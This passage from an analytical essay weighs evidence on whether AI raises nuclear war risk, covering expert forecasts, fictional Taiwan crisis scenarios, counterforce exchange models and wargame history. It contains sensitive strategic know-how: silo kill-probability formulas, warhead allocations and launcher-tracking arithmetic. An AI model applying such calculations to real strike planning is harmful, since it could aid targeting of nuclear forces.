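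*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey. Participants estimated how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. They included "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median as a yearly chance |
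|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | about 0.2% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | about 0.05% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | about 0.5% |

The specialists' median estimate is five times the superforecasters', and the specialists differ even more among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 18.5 percent or more. There has been no nuclear war since 1949, but that is compatible with any yearly chance up to about 3.8 percent, so we can't use it to tell whose estimate is closer.

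The superforecasters' track record is only a limited reason to side with them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions that were settled within one to six months. Those questions gave forecasters frequent feedback on events that sometimes happened. Forecasters who habitually expect little to change do well on such questions, and they would also do well on nuclear war until one occurred.

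Since nobody can score the main forecast before 2045, participants also predicted one another's answers and made forecasts that can be scored by 2026 or 2030. Predicting colleagues well shows that someone understands the field's opinions, which could all be wrong. The nearer forecasts are a better check, but a limited one. For example, the median specialist gave Iran a 25 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 30 percent. Good scores on that question would show skill at forecasting proliferation, which the older results already suggest specialists have.

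The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, though that possibility is central to the argument that AI could make disarming strikes feasible. Many participants expected an effect but disagreed about its direction. Participants also considered a proposal for the five long-established nuclear powers to agree on how to assess AI in NC3 and to suspend high-risk uses. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent.

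These figures are evidence of what informed people believe. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests treating the amount of disagreement among experts as a sign of how uncertain a forecast is. Wide disagreement shows that at least some of the experts are wrong, but close agreement doesn't show that a forecast is reliable, because they could all be relying on the same sources.

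### Johnson's Taiwan scenarios

Johnson turns to fiction because he thinks the other methods depend too much on the past. Statistics about old wars can't include weapons that nobody has used, and theories drawn from the Cold War have a similar weakness. A story can include such weapons if the technology exists or is in development and the events make sense in theory. He says his scenarios "illustrate and test (not predict or prove)" the assumptions behind a popular view of nuclear crises.

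In that view, which he calls the red-line model, both sides fear nuclear war so much that a small attack carries a negligible risk of starting one. Johnson prefers the brinkmanship model, in which small attacks always carry some nuclear risk because nobody fully controls a crisis. His first scenario takes less than an hour and a half, one morning in 2030:

1. At 6:30, a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it, the day after a senior American delegation visited Taipei.
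2. Within 20 minutes, bots and faked videos have inflamed the incident beyond Beijing's ability to respond.
3. Cyberattacks hit American and Taiwanese systems, and China's mobile nuclear launchers start to move. An American AI adviser recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait.
4. A Chinese AI adviser interprets American military communications as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons.
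5. At 7:50, Chinese leaders approve strikes on American forces in the Pacific.
6. At 7:55, the American system warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear response. The exchange that follows kills millions.

In the second scenario, China invades Taiwan, and a swarm of Chinese drones that has lost contact with its commanders cripples an American aircraft carrier. An American bomber, escorted by drones, attacks the naval base on Hainan that houses China's missile submarines. Beijing interprets the attack as an attempt to destroy its nuclear deterrent, strikes American bases in Japan and Guam, and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii.

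Both stories expose an assumption that is easy to miss. In the first, neither side uses fully autonomous weapons and human leaders approve the decisive attacks, so the governments could claim to have kept their promises about human control. The promises fail because the leaders have five minutes and see only information that machines have already interpreted.

The scenarios can't test the red-line model, though, because Johnson chose both the events and the endings. He recommends exploring paths on which a crisis calms down, yet both of his scenarios end in nuclear use. He concedes that the method relies on unfalsifiable hypotheses and is open to groupthink, but he still concludes that the article "finds support" for the brinkmanship model. He also hopes that an imagined war between the United States and China will reduce the bias toward the two familiar pairs of countries. It adds variety,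 but an invented case can't correct a biased sample, because its author selects the outcome.

The stories show that a small clash could lead to nuclear war. This isn't evidence against the red-line model, because in that model, as Johnson describes it, the risk is negligible, not impossible. A fairer test would give the same opening to several writers, including some who accept the red-line model, and compare where the escalation stops in each version.

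### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Suppose each of the six steps in the first scenario is 70 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is then 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, so it probably won't happen even though each step is more likely than not once the earlier ones have happened. Adding a seventh step that is also 70 percent likely would lower the chance to about 8 percent.

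Readers tend to find a scenario more likely as it gains detail, because each added detail explains how one event leads to the next. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the break alone must be at least as likely as the break and an invasion together.

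Defenders of scenarios can reply that the 12 percent applies to one route, and there may be many. Ten independent routes, each with a 12 percent chance, would give a 71 percent chance that at least one happens. People are also bad at adding up such risks. Tetlock and colleagues note that a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war amounts to 63 percent over a century, and most forecasters in their data raised their estimates too slowly as the period grew longer. Readers can therefore overestimate the probability of the scenario they read while underestimating the combined risk from scenarios nobody has written.

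The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the routes are rarely independent. If all ten require a leader to accept a machine's advice to use nuclear weapons, and leaders would do that only 5 percent of the time, their combined probability cannot exceed 5 percent, however many routes there are. Writing more scenarios would not reveal that figure, because scenarios show what could happen, and measuring how likely it is takes other evidence.

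### What a single case can show

The detailed account of the Patriot shootdowns shows that a new safety procedure changed what a familiar switch did. A table of accidents would miss this and record only two errors. One case is enough to establish that this can happen, and inspectors at a nuclear command center can use it to ask which procedures changed after the last false alarm and whether anybody checked how the changes affected everything else.

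By Petrov's account, the investigators of the 1983 alarm tried to blame him because they did not want to admit that the satellites had entered service with flaws. Officers who learn that reporting a fault brings trouble may not report the next one. That would make the equipment look more reliable than it is, both to the people who depend on it and to anyone who later trains software on its records. Interviews and players' discussions in a wargame can uncover this kind of pressure.

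Fiction can be useful in the same way if it leads someone to check a fact. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenage hacker gets into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Rombach recounts that President Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether the plot was plausible. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think", and in 1984 the administration issued a directive on computer security. Vessey could answer because the computers existed and people could examine them. A government could also check part of Johnson's first scenario by finding out whether its AI adviser and its human analysts draw on the same data, but whether a president would order a nuclear strike on the adviser's recommendation is still speculation.

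## Could AI make a disarming strike possible? The argument and the calculations

The most discussed speculative claim about AI and nuclear war is that AI will make disarming strikes possible by finding weapons that are safe today because nobody can locate them. Five things would have to be true for such a strike to work:

1. AI finds the opponent's mobile missiles and submarines.
2. The attacker destroys everything it has found, almost simultaneously, before the opponent can launch.
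3. Missile defenses stop whatever survives.
4. The opponent does not adapt in time.
5. Leaders trust an attack that nobody has ever tried.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the fullest recent case for the claim in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. He also made the case in a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which the newsletter AI Frontiers published in June 2026. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argued in their interview with 80,000 Hours that most of the five conditions will probably not hold.

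Part of this disagreement is about physics and numbers, and analysts have used exchange models to study that part since the Cold War. These models calculate how many weapons would survive a nuclear attack, given assumptions about accuracy, reliability, detection and the number of weapons. Missile silos are the simplest case because attackers already know where they are and don't need AI to find them.

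### An attack on silos

Analysts call the distance within which a warhead destroys its target the lethal radius. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads aimed at a point will land. If a warhead works, its chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²).

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its silo. When the lethal radius is three times the CEP, the exponent is 9 and the chance is 99.8 percent. Some missiles fail on the way, so analysts multiply this chance by the missile's reliability. At 80 percent reliability, one warhead has about an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, and two warheads from different missiles both fail about 4 percent of the time. An attack with two warheads on each of 100 silos would therefore leave about four silos intact on average, and the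 chance of leaving none is under 2 percent.

In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) applied this method to a fear at the time that the Soviet Union could destroy the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in their silos. A half-megaton Soviet warhead had to explode within about 300 meters of a silo to destroy it, and its CEP was about 250 meters. The formula gives one warhead a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo and two warheads an 86 percent chance. Results like the second figure alarmed Washington. Bunn and Tsipis then made the assumptions less favorable to the attacker, one at a time.

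| Assumption, with two warheads per silo | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% |
| 75% of missiles work | 72% |
| Also, silos are 20% harder than expected | 68% |
| Or reliability is 10% lower than expected | 67% |
| Or the CEP is 10% larger | 66% |
| Or the effective yield is 25% lower | 66% |
| Or debris from the first explosions disrupts the second wave | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

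Debris from one nuclear explosion can destroy warheads that arrive later, a problem called "fratricide". A half-megaton explosion lifts thousands of tons of dirt into the air, and hitting a particle of a few grams at six kilometers per second would probably destroy a warhead. If the attacker waits for the dust to settle, the victim has time to launch the missiles that the first wave missed.

Each change is modest, but together they reduce the share of silos destroyed from almost nine-tenths to less than half. Pimpale mentions a secret American study from the same year, which indicated that new MX missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions. The assumptions would have to be very generous, because an attacker needs a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each silo to have an even chance of destroying them all. With the 80 percent reliability used above, that takes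 five warheads per silo, or about 7,000 in all.

Flight tests can reduce the uncertainty in some of these inputs, but not by much. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the United States typically tested a new missile 25 to 30 times in the first stages of deployment. If 24 of 30 tests succeed, the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 92 percent. In the example with 100 silos, changing only the reliability from 61 to 92 percent reduces the average number of surviving silos from 15 to fewer than one. The hardness of the silos is even more uncertain, because nobody has ever exposed one to a nuclear explosion.

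### Lieber and Press's results

Missiles have become much more accurate since 1983. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their 2017 article, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent today. The formula implies that the ratio of lethal radius to CEP grew about fivefold.

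They conclude that a plausible strike could destroy 200 silos. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo and failures are independent, two warheads per silo would leave an average of two silos intact, with a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. A third warhead per silo would raise that chance to 82 percent. Their conclusion is therefore reasonable for an attacker willing to use 600 warheads.

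Better accuracy also reduces fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another. In Ludvik's summary, Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads either fail in flight or hit, so a second warhead meets an explosion at its target only if the first has already destroyed the silo. This argument holds for a single silo, but Bunn and Tsipis also worried that dust clouds from explosions at neighboring silos, about eight kilometers apart, would merge within ten minutes. The attacker would have to land both warheads on every silo in a field before then.

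Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, modeled a surprise American attack on all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces, not just its silos. University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance* reports that Russia had 55 percent fewer intercontinental missiles than in 1990, 39 percent fewer bombers and 80 percent fewer missile submarines. In the model, Russia had nothing left to retaliate with. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, explained that they chose Russia as the hardest case for their argument and used the same models that analysts had once used to show that neither superpower could win.

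### What the critics changed

In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, Blair and Chen (2006) accepted most of the model's data on numbers, yields and ranges but objected to three other inputs.

The first objection was about accuracy. Public estimates of missile accuracy differ by 30 percent or more, and Blair and Chen thought Lieber and Press had picked optimistic ones. They warned that the chance of destroying silos would "plummet" if the real errors were 40 or 50 percent larger. This objection is serious for mediocre missiles but fairly weak for the most accurate ones. In the 100-silo example, a CEP 50 percent larger lowers the ratio from 3 to 2, and about six silos survive instead of four. If the ratio started at 1.5, it would fall to 1, and the number of survivors would rise from 14 to 36.

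Blair and Chen's point about alert levels is stronger. The model assumed that the United States could arm its bombers and position its submarines without Russia noticing. In 2006 American bombers carried no weapons in peacetime. Blair and Chen estimated that the first bombers would need at least 12 hours to get ready and most of the force would need 72 hours. They called the process "noisy" and easy to detect.

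Blair and Chen also questioned how the model treated Russia's 291 truck-mounted SS-25 missiles. It assumed either that all of them were in their 40 garrisons or that about nine were in the field, where American satellites could see them. Blair and Chen's sources said that at least one regiment, and often two, was usually in the field, and they found no good evidence that satellites could reliably track the trucks. *Open to question* (2006) argued that even if Russia kept only 150 land-based missiles in the future, about half would probably be mobile.

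With these corrections, Blair and Chen raised the estimated number of surviving mobile missiles from zero to somewhere between "a handful" and tens. The change is small compared with the whole arsenal the model began with, but it means the opponent could still destroy several cities instead of being disarmed. It comes almost entirely from assumptions about what people would notice and do, which can't be derived from the formula for silos.

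The ability to find mobile missiles was the weakest part of the 2006 model, and it's the part that AI might change.

### Finding mobile launchers

The best-known calculation concerns North Korea. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) reports Lieber and Press's finding that 20 radar satellites could observe at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones outside its airspace and four inside could watch about 97 percent of the roads continuously.

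Loss points out that the calculation covers only the sensors and assumes that somebody will recognize any launcher that appears in a radar image. Human analysts would quickly fall behind with so many images, and AI could do this work instead. Winter-Levy, although skeptical of the overall argument, told 80,000 Hours that AI is well suited to this kind of pattern recognition. Governments have plenty of pictures to train it on, because China parades its launchers through Beijing.

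In 1991 the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles over 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects hit seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked like launchers on the sensors. Sensors are far better now, but an attacker could still wrongly believe it was succeeding, as the aircrews did in 1991.

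Launchers are also rare, which makes it hard to train software to recognize them. Suppose 50 of them share the roads with 100,000 other trucks. A program that never identified a launcher would still classify about 99.95 percent of the vehicles correctly. A program that recognized 99 percent of launchers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other trucks would produce about 1,000 false targets along with about 50 real ones. Loss describes how engineers can add artificial pictures of launchers to the training data, at the risk of teaching the program to flag more ordinary trucks. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2019, and attackers can check one sensor against another. But an opponent can build decoys, which are cheaper than launchers.

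A target can also move while the attacker's missile is in flight. In 30 minutes, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, a truck driving at 40 kilometers per hour could end up anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. If the truck is about as fragile as a city building, a half-megaton warhead would destroy it anywhere within about 3.2 kilometers, an area of 32 square kilometers. An attacker who lost sight of one truck at launch would need about 40 warheads to cover the larger area. If the missiles came from a submarine and arrived in ten minutes, the attacker would need only four or five. Roads and hills limit where the truck can go, which helps the attacker, but doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area to cover.

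AI would help most by keeping track of a launcher until the explosion. Fifty satellite passes a day leave gaps of about 29 minutes, long enough for a truck to travel 19 kilometers. Continuous coverage has to come from drones, and those inside North Korea would have to survive its air defenses. The North Korean results also don't carry over to larger countries. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press say so themselves in a footnote about Russia and China.

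A government that tests its software on its own hidden trucks could let an independent team design the decoys and record how often the software loses a truck and for how long. Good results would considerably strengthen the claim that AI could make a disarming strike possible against small countries with few roads.

### Do the misses come one by one or all at once?

Suppose the tests go well, and the attacker has a known chance of finding and destroying each of 50 launchers. The chance of destroying all 50 still depends on whether the failures are independent of one another.

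| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of no survivors, if independent | Chance of no survivors, if all share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 99.9% |

The third column shows the usual calculation, and the results are discouraging for the attacker. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, at least one survives in two out of five strikes.

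The last column assumes that the attacker finds all the launchers or misses all of them. This could happen if one program processes every image and the opponent either has or hasn't discovered a way to fool it. At 90 percent, the average number of survivors is still five, but nine times in ten none would survive, and one time in ten all 50 would. If the failures were independent, more than ten launchers would almost never survive.

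Bunn and Tsipis made the same distinction for missiles. Random errors average out over 2,000 warheads, like 2,000 rolls of a die, but an error shared by a whole missile field, such as a mistake in the map or an unusual wind, is more like a single roll. They thought shared errors well above 100 meters were a realistic possibility in a real attack.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. AI may push it toward the last column by replacing many analysts, who make different mistakes, with copies of one program. That makes both a perfect strike and total failure more likely.

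No test short of war can show which assumption holds. Tracking launchers in peacetime would show whether misses tend to cluster under ordinary conditions, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that appears only when the opponent jams the satellites, scatters its launchers and uses a trick it has been saving. An attacker could correctly identify launchers a million times and still not know whether its 50 chances to fail are independent or share a single cause.

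### Finding submarines

Pimpale avoids much of the difficulty of finding launchers by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile missiles in garrisons, their bombers on airfields and most of their submarines in port. The attacker knows these locations, so it only has to find the few submarines at sea.

There may be very few missile submarines at sea. Blair and Chen report that Russian missile submarines made three patrols in 2005. If each lasted 78 days, as was typical in the 1980s, Russia had none on patrol for at least 131 days that year. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War.

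In an AI Frontiers article, Pimpale proposes three tools for finding submerged submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint surface wake of a moving submarine. In clear weather, satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. AI would make the drones more independent and combine the data.

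Most of Winter-Levy's objections to such schemes are about physics. Navies have to search by sound, which the ocean distorts. Submarines are getting quieter while shipping makes the sea noisier, and some are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. Covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't stay out for long. The defender can also mislead searchers by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

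AI can extract a weak signal from noise only if a sensor recorded it. The dispute is therefore more about the sensors than about the AI, and outsiders know very little about the sensors. Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press had to use Cold War data because navies keep the current data secret. The Cold War data show that submarines were once vulnerable and could be again, but not that they are vulnerable now.

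An attacker also has less room for error with submarines than with trucks. If a navy knows where each of five submarines is 90 percent of the time, and its lapses are independent, it knows where all five are only 59 percent of the time. Missing one could leave up to 200 warheads intact.

A navy could learn a lot by trying to follow its own submarines for months and recording every hour it loses contact, but it would still have to guess what an enemy's decoys sound like.

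### Striking before the victim can launch

The silo calculation is irrelevant if the missile has already left its silo. The attacker has to destroy weapons spread over a continent and under the sea before the victim can respond to the first sign of an attack.

Pimpale thinks speed could solve this. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast, or weapons placed in orbit, could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a launch. Cyberattacks and deliberate false alarms could delay that decision further.

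Blair and Chen partly agree. They judged that Russia had probably lost the ability to launch on warning once the United States began deploying accurate, powerful submarine missiles in 1992. But they put the American advantage at between seconds and a few minutes, and thought no careful planner would rely on it. Russia had built and practiced a system for launching quickly, and a full-scale attack would involve so many launches from so many directions that even a decrepit warning network would probably detect it.

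An attacker might try to block the launch order instead of destroying the missiles. Blair and Chen considered an attack on Russia's command system the only plausible way to leave Russia with no usable weapons, and Lieber and Press had left that option out of their model. AI could help by finding flaws in the software that carries orders. But Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarine commanders also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed and which may contain an order to retaliate. Russia's Perimeter system is meant for the same situation.

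Attackers also can't test malware on the real network, because the victim might discover it and think an attack had begun. They would have to test it on a copy built from whatever they know about one of the best-guarded systems in the world.

The decisive evidence would be how long the victim actually needs to launch. Each government can measure its own launch time in exercises but has to estimate its opponent's, and an error of three minutes in that estimate could reverse the result.

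### Stopping what survives

Missile defense would allow the attacker to miss a few weapons. Pimpale calls it the part that makes the whole scheme viable.

Pimpale assumes the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If four missiles survive, as in the silo example, and each carries one warhead, the defender could fire 11 interceptors at each and would have a greater than 99.9 percent chance of stopping all four.

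If each missile also releases nine decoys that the radar can't distinguish from the warhead, the 44 interceptors face 40 objects, and nearly every object gets a single shot. The chance of stopping all four real warheads drops to about 10 percent. Even the first result, without decoys, assumes that interceptors miss independently of one another. If they miss because of a shared flaw, firing 11 at one missile is little better than firing one.

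AI could improve these odds by recognizing decoys. Winter-Levy doubts that it would help enough, because the software needs reliable data on enemy decoys, and enemies can hide them or stage misleading tests. He also mentions a proposed American defense system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale expects large numbers of interceptors to solve the problem. If AI makes them cheap enough, a leading country could put about 100,000 in orbit and thousands more on the ground. The AI Frontiers article explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to stop it. The defense loses if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but wins if AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the opponent lacks similar AI. But the relevant comparison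 may be with decoys, and a $100,000 interceptor still costs ten times as much as a $10,000 decoy.

Even perfect defense against missiles wouldn't stop every form of retaliation. Winter-Levy points to nuclear torpedoes such as Poseidon and to bombs smuggled in ahead of time, as Ukraine smuggled its drones into Russia.

### Would the opponent stand still?

Both sides of the recent debate agree that a careful defender could counter any one of these technologies, but they disagree about whether the defender could keep up.

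Pimpale argues that AI would let a country with a sufficient lead develop and deploy the necessary systems in two to five years, and answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next. The AI Frontiers article predicts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, because so much of the money goes to engineers, lawyers and managers.

The article's own figures suggest a saving of less than tenfold. At the two rocket companies it examines, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on making and launching the products. If AI eliminated all the costs in the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. The article argues that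 production includes a lot of office work and overpriced components, so a cut that large isn't impossible, but this part of the argument has the least evidence.

Software progress probably won't hold the attacker back. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks on its own by the early 2030s, and by late 2026 the best models were already finishing some tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace, however capable AI becomes.

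The defender has many options that need no advanced technology. It can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive its launchers faster and send more submarines to sea. Winter-Levy stresses that a country can do these things without matching its rival's AI. Lieber and Press, who usually take the other side of this argument, concede that with time and motivation "many countries could greatly increase the survivability of their forces."

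In Pimpale's scenario, a surprise attack is easiest against an opponent at its peacetime level of alert, but the attacker first has to launch an enormous number of satellites and interceptors. Everyone would see the launches, and a worried opponent could raise its alert level. Pimpale suggests disguising some of the weapons, perhaps as data centers in space, but admits that espionage could expose the plan. Keeping a project of this size secret for several years seems to me the least believable part of the scenario.

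The argument is more convincing when the target is a weak country. The Belfer Center summary predicts that the most powerful states will be able to protect their forces, while poorer states with small arsenals will struggle. North Korea, for example, can't easily add submarines or spread its launchers over a larger territory.

Some of these adaptations, such as keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, would be dangerous. Loss expects that opponents will plan for the worst regardless of what AI can actually do, so the belief that AI threatens their weapons could cause much of the harm.

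The cost argument can at least be tested. Pimpale's forecast will look much more plausible if AI-assisted companies start delivering satellites and interceptors at a tenth of today's prices, and much less plausible if prices fall by half and deployment still takes a decade.

### Would leaders trust it?

Analysts can use an exchange model to test whether an attacker's warheads are accurate and numerous enough and how much a change in reliability matters, but not whether several hundred people would carry out their parts of an unrehearsed attack on time, or whether a president would order it. Bunn and Tsipis thought an attacker would have to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. Loss adds that nobody can validate AI for such an attack without using it, which risks nuclear war.

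Lieber and Press think leaders might launch a disarming strike despite the risk of retaliation. According to Blair and Chen, Lieber and Press see no historical support for the idea that the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter a stronger country.

China is a useful test of this because nobody has attacked its small arsenal. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified exchange model to assess China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

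Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* explains the reasoning behind that standard. China relies on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping an opponent unsure that a disarming strike would succeed completely. In the table of 50 launchers, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one has a 60 percent chance of complete success. The defender's retaliation is not assured by the usual Western standard, but by China's, a 40 percent chance of losing at least one city may be enough to deter the attacker. Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to work. According to Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, he attributes China's choice to its faith in the nuclear taboo and its preference for political control over survivability.

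Wu's result counts against the view that a vulnerable arsenal invites attack. Blair and Chen make a similar argument about Russia. If its forces were as vulnerable as Lieber and Press calculated, they had been vulnerable since the early 1990s, yet the arms race and crises that the theory predicts had not followed. But relations between the nuclear powers were mostly calm in those years. The period shows that vulnerability doesn't cause an attack by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a war over Taiwan.

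A strike also doesn't have to destroy every enemy weapon to tempt a leader. Damage limitation means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm from a nuclear war that leaders think they can't avoid. Glaser and Fetter (2016) treat whether the United States should keep this ability against China as a central question for its nuclear strategy. Loss thinks AI could make such an attack "good enough" for a leader who believes the other side is about to launch.

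In the silo example, suppose an opponent has 100 missiles and a first strike would leave it with four, which it would certainly fire. If the leader waits, the opponent might fire all 100. A leader who cared only about the expected number of incoming missiles would do better to strike whenever the chance of that was above 4 percent. Few leaders would reason so coldly, and striking first makes a possible nuclear war certain. But if AI reduced the four survivors to one, the threshold would fall to 1 percent, and in a bad enough crisis many leaders would put the chance of an attack higher than that.

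## Wargames with human players

Researchers have people play through a crisis to study whether leaders would order a nuclear attack. A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Umpires, rules or software determine what follows from the players' moves, a process called adjudication.

In a computer simulation, software makes the choices as well as working out the results. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* mentions one from the 1980s, the RAND Strategy Assessment System, in which rule-based programs called Sams and Ivans stood in for American and Soviet leaders. Its users stopped using it as a decision-making tool because they couldn't follow the rules behind the programs' behavior. In a military exercise, real crews practice real procedures, often following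 a script. In a planning discussion, people say what they would do, but no opponent responds and nobody faces the consequences of a bad choice. People use these names loosely, and many events called "tabletop exercises" are wargames.

### A crisis game step by step

Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, described three games at RAND, a research organization that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Players could choose anything from diplomacy to general nuclear war. The first game, the North Flank Exercise, involved 17 people and took about a month to prepare and run, though the play itself lasted only two afternoons:

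1. A political scientist wrote a detailed scenario about a crisis in Northern Europe in 1966, and staff prepared maps and data on each side's forces.
2. A Blue team of five played the United States and Norway, and a Red team of five played the Soviet Union. A Control team played every other country and acted as umpire.
3. Control described the opening of the crisis. Blue and Red then went to separate rooms, where each had about an hour to agree on plans and the reasons for them.
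4. Everyone met again, and both teams revealed their plans.
5. Control ruled on what would have happened, and the teams went away to plan their next moves.
6. Control spent the next morning devising new events that would force the teams to sharpen their policies, and play continued that afternoon.

The joint sessions let players explain their reasoning as they played. In most games, players do this in a debrief at the end. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential because much of a game's value is in how and why the players reached their decisions.

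Averch and Lavin acknowledged that an hour was too short for five people without a clear leader to combine their views into one plan. They also noted that revealing the plans told each team what the other intended, which leaders in a real crisis rarely know. Across the three games, they found that differences in structure could change how fast a crisis escalated.

### What one game can show

*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) divides wargames by purpose. Teaching games make ideas such as deterrence concrete for students and officers. In exploratory games, experts work through a problem to find out what matters in it. Analytical games are meant to answer a specific question, such as whether an AI adviser makes nuclear use more likely. Answering that question takes many plays under controlled conditions, some with the adviser and some without.

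Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often treat exploratory games as analytical ones. The worry goes back to at least 1964, when three RAND researchers, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, debated crisis games by internal mail, as described in *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine warned that many readers would take a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if the wording allowed it.

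An exploratory game can show what players overlook. A U.S. Department of Defense report (2014) describes a game about amphibious warfare in which the China team deliberately avoided hitting American forces but didn't realize that its other attacks were enough to bring the United States into the war. The American team then struck the Chinese mainland, which was China's "red line" for escalation. Neither team had intended to provoke the other this much. Planners can then check whether real governments might misjudge each other in the same way.

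But one game provides almost no evidence of how often an outcome would occur. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) used two tabletop exercises to study nuclear coercion in a long war over Taiwan. Suppose two such games both ended without a nuclear exchange. By the formula used earlier for quiet years, the chance of an exchange in each game could still be as high as 78 percent. This estimate assumes that future players would be like the earlier ones, and it applies to the game, not to a real war.

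### Rival games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two groups at RAND built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021) reconstructs both from the archives.

RAND's mathematicians hoped to test strategies scientifically, so they represented the world in numbers. Their players managed 19 countries with simple economies and could see one another's boards. A table listed fixed losses for a hydrogen bomb attack, such as half of a country's capital and 30 percent of its people. The players were quick to use these weapons. One round opened with American and Soviet hydrogen bomb attacks, and the player running the Middle East then occupied both countries.

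RAND's social scientists thought this design was ridiculous. In their own game, specialists played the governments they knew best and submitted written moves to referees, who could reject unrealistic moves and leak secret ones. A separate team played "nature" and added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. They played four games between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. The last game ran for a month and included three senior diplomats. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious in the game as the leaders they had criticized.

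Emery argues that the second game's realism made players feel responsible for the consequences, and that this held them back from using nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the games differed in almost everything, including the players, the rules and how much each side could see. In one of the social scientists' games, the Soviet team also chose a "peaceful" foreign policy, which gave the others little reason to use nuclear weapons. Emery acknowledges that nobody knows why the mathematicians' players were so ready to use them.

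### Officials who held back

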